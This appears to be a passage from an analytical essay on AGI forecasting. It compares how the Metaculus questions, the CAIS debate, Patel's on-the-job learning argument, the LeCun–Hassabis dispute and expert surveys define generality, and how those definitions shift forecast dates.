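A less demanding question has become more widely quoted. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single unified system to pass a text-only Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, outscore three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for instance, or describe what it sees in the game, so a program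 that just passes each task to one of four specialist systems wouldn't count.

The Metaculus median has moved back and forth. It was October 2027 when 1,523 people had made forecasts, and October 2026 when 1,581 had. Metaculus's July 2026 list of AGI questions, with about 1,800 forecasters, gives August 2028.

The forecast more likely moved later because of the question's detailed criteria than because forecasters thought the necessary abilities were further away, since AI systems improved a great deal over this period. The question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on the public web has probably seen many more. Somebody also has to run the tests, and developers have little reason to do so. The 2028 date may therefore reflect the criteria as much as expected progress in AI.

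Metaculus's stronger question also requires a single system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to identify it as a machine, and it must have general robotic skills, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions. The median forecast was July 2032 when the weaker question's median was October 2027, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The two medians have stayed between four and five years apart. Both forecasts come from the same site, so most of that gap presumably comes from the difference in criteria.

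### Are many services enough?

The single-system requirement excludes what K. Eric Drexler considers the more likely route to general AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which many AI systems each provide a bounded service, such as translation. One of these services is developing new ones, so when people need a skill that no existing system has, AI-assisted research produces a system that has it. The collection can eventually do any task, although no single system in it can. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler says this comprehensiveness takes the place of the generality in AGI.

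Drexler argues that a general agent would offer no compelling value to people who already had the services, though he doesn't deny that developers could build one. If he is right, the combination lag hardly matters for forecasts of economic effects, because nobody would have to wait for the combined model.

Richard Ngo accepts much of the first half of this account in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He expects services that can replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs to arrive significantly before a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. For example, a network might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as people do. But he expects unified agents to outcompete services eventually.

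One reason to expect generalist systems is that many tasks don't divide neatly among specialists. While writing his response, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how separate services for understanding and essay-writing could share that work. People could design the connections between services, but training usually finds better ones. Different services would also need many of the same abilities, so putting those in one system would be efficient, particularly if it could learn new tasks without retraining. Ngo also points out that whatever decides which services to combine for an unfamiliar job would itself need a broad understanding of the world.

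The economist Robin Hanson responded in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019) by asking whether AI abilities will come in a few large lumps or many small pieces. He has long expected small pieces, which would let many firms trade specialised services, as they do in the rest of the economy, without one system getting far ahead.

Gwern, by contrast, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that choose their own actions will be more capable and more profitable than systems that only advise people. This argument supports agents but not necessarily general ones, since an agent can be narrow, as AlphaGo was. His reply to people unimpressed by Gato makes a better case for generality. He argued that most uses of software are too small to justify building a specialist by hand, so an agent that could learn each one almost instantly would be used for them by default.

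Developers now train a broad base model first and make most of their language specialists from it, whereas Drexler expected them to build broad abilities by combining focused ones. Customers use a single set of weights for translation, legal research and programming. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well.

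It does fit some of what has happened since. Xiaomi and DeepSeek train specialists in separate fields and then combine them, and agents call other programs as tools. DeepSeek's agent also builds training environments for new skills, which is a modest version of a service that develops services. Ngo's forecast about jobs remains untested, because neither specialists nor generalists have replaced people in most of the difficult jobs.

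Shah suggested a compromise that fits the record fairly well. At any time, systems that people have assembled from parts will do best on the hardest tasks. As data, models and computation grow, a single trained system takes over those tasks, and people assemble new systems for harder ones. In programming contests and olympiad mathematics, general models overtook assembled systems such as o1-ioi within about a year. If the same held in other fields, the combination lag would be short. But developers had worked intensively on programming and mathematics, so the lag could be much longer in fields that get less attention.

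### Patel's argument against short timelines

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies now build training environments to teach models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. The laboratories' spending suggests to him that they expect models won't learn this way soon.

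Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel replies that her job contains many such small tasks, and that other laboratories prepare their slides differently. Nobody can build a training pipeline for each task. Human workers are valuable because they learn such things from a few explanations and some experience.

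Patel considers two objections. The first is that laboratories only need to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn efficiently. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that laboratories are training models for consulting work, which suggests they aren't relying on this plan, since an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make PowerPoint slides. The second objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

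A long comment on the essay defends the picture in *AI 2027*, though its writer now expects events to take longer than in the scenario. The writer argues that automated researchers wouldn't need special insight, only the ability to speed up ordinary research. If human-like learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, systems that automate all coding and help interpret experiments might reduce that to 1 to 3 years. Practice in enough different environments might also teach models to handle unfamiliar situations by taking notes, without any change to their weights.

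The comment also suggests that a large group of AI systems could learn quickly even if each member learns slowly. Suppose a person needs 100 days to learn a job and an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience. Twenty thousand copies could collect that experience in five days. The writer concedes that this wouldn't work for learning something like how to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

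Patel's dilemma is too stark, because a laboratory that expects human-like learners in three years could still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. Buying environments is therefore compatible with fairly short timelines, though it's harder to reconcile with a belief that such learners are only months away. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence that models can learn through notes, but a game takes far less time to learn than a job.

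Patel uses revenue as a measure of how useful models are, and it has grown quickly since he wrote. He expected laboratories to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Reports from Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026) and Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026) imply combined revenue of about $135 billion a year for Anthropic and OpenAI, although both rely on unnamed sources. That is ahead of what his forecast suggests, but roughly a hundredth of the tens of trillions of dollars that he says knowledge workers earn.

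Patel and his critics have a similarly broad idea of AGI, so definitions explain little of their dispute. Patel defines AGI as the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects it within a decade or two, and expects human-level learning on the job to take 5 to 10 years. His critics disagree with him about how well skills transfer and how much AI can speed up AI research.

### LeCun and Hassabis

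Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagree largely because they define general intelligence differently. LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is true of today's large AI models. LeCun cited people's weakness at chess as evidence of their limits, and Hassabis answered that it was remarkable that people had invented chess at all.

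Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) set out the case in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They reply to Hassabis that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, but neither helps a forecaster much, because "enough time, memory and data" doesn't specify how much is enough, and most problems people can't solve are ones nobody wants solved.

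Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a fixed amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each one, and that tasks sharing a network can interfere with one another. They therefore doubt that a system trained both to fold proteins and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task. They would build the best available specialists and, where necessary, engineer ways for them to work together. They accept that more computation tends to beat built-in expertise, so future developers may need to know less about proteins, but they think a protein model will still gain from concentrating on proteins.

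This is plausible for proteins and laundry, which have little in common. It's less persuasive for office work, because the number of useful jobs is finite, tasks that share features can take less data to learn together than separately, and Xiaomi's combined model scored about as well as its specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues also count mixture-of-experts models as evidence for specialisation, but these models, including MiMo-V2-Flash, are generalists by the definition used here, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as a generalist.

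The goal they propose in place of AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", also sounds rather general, and it is more demanding than many definitions of AGI. A system that met it could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills, which is close to McCarthy's sense of generality.

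LeCun expects AGI much later than many of his critics do, and he called predictions of its arrival within a year or two "completely delusional". He bases this view mainly on his belief that language models can't learn enough about the physical world, and the argument for specialisation doesn't imply a date. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis also described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI. A month earlier, his DeepMind colleague Shane Legg had said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive by 2028. The two statements are compatible if minimal AGI falls well short of what Hassabis means by human-level AGI.

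### Is generality cheaper than many narrow systems?

*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks what would be lost if people had every ability they want from AGI, but in separate narrow models. If nothing would be lost, the main reason to build a generalist is that it might cost less. The essay doubts that it would, because large general models are expensive to train and specialised ones seem much more efficient. It also asks whether anyone could model the costs mathematically.

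A very simple one shows what the answer depends on. Let $B$ be the cost of a general base model, $a$ the cost of adapting it to each kind of work, and $c$ the cost of building a separate specialist from scratch. For $n$ kinds of work, the general route is cheaper when

$$B + na < nc, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{B}{c-a}$$

If the base model costs $1 billion, each adaptation $1 million and each separate specialist $11 million (all invented figures), the general route is cheaper when there are more than 100 kinds of work to cover. Gwern makes a version of this point about small uses. A general model that needs almost no adaptation can serve thousands of them.

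The comparison changes if the specialists come from the same base model, as the medical versions of Gemma did. Both routes then include the cost of training that model, so the choice depends more on running costs, which are often lower for a small specialist. The essay's remark that specialised models are more efficient is therefore fair for a company that can start from somebody else's base model. It applies less to the total cost of creating that company's specialist, which includes training the base model.

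The essay also compares a system with 1,000 skills and no transfer between them to one with 100 skills that can extend each to slightly unfamiliar tasks. The second could be far more valuable if each new skill helps it learn the next. This is the difference between Minsky's and McCarthy's senses of generality, and it matters more to a forecaster than the price of the base model.

### Where generality enters current forecasts

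One way to forecast AGI is to list the abilities still missing. *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (shash42, 2025) separates generality (usefulness across many fields) from intelligence (learning new skills from little experience) and agency (carrying out long chains of actions). The post argues that progress comes in jumps as researchers unlock each ability, so smooth trends in test scores don't show when the next jump will come. This approach resembles the model in which a general agent can't be built until the last ability it needs is available, and both have the same weakness, which is that the date depends on abilities nobody yet knows how to produce.

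The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single field, programming. An AI that outperforms the best programmers appears in March 2027, and superintelligence, which outperforms people at every cognitive task, follows in December. The AI Futures Project's more recent model also starts with an automated coder and continues to an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The forecast for the automated coder can draw on METR's time horizons for software tasks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead think these horizons are doubling every 4 to 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April 2026).

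No comparable trend covers all the other fields needed for the second milestone, so the step from coder to broad expert relies on automated research to help AI catch up in those fields. Suppose AI's ability in a field is two years behind its ability in programming, and AI makes research five times as fast. If only more research is needed, AI catches up in about five months. If AI also needs experience that has to be collected in hospitals or homes at ordinary speed, catching up could still take most of the two years.

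Survey questions specify how general the AI must be. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defines AGI as AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single lagging occupation is enough to delay it. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about tasks and occupations separately (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

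| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question (July 2026) | Pass four tests as one system | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question (July 2026) | Pass harder tests, including robotics, as one system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
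| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks (2023) | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations (2023) | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Combined with the conditional median date of 2050, this implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so an unconditional median would be later. The 40% is approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

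The 69-year gap between AI Impacts' two questions is hard to explain by any real difference between the events. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Neither question requires a single system to do everything. The gap probably comes largely from the questions' wording and what respondents had in mind. The survey asked about several particular jobs before asking about all occupations, which may have reminded people of obstacles they would otherwise have missed. The gap was even wider in the 2022 edition, with medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

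More concrete questions avoid some of this trouble. An earlier edition asked about 32 specific milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades those predictions, but deciding when AI first reached a milestone was still "hard and subjective".

It's harder to say how much of the gap between Metaculus's October 2032 and the institute's 2050 comes from definitions. Metaculus's handful of tests is an easier target than every non-physical occupation, although its robotics requirement makes it harder. The two forecasts also come from different people, and the institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Separating the two causes would require asking the same people about both definitions at the same time.
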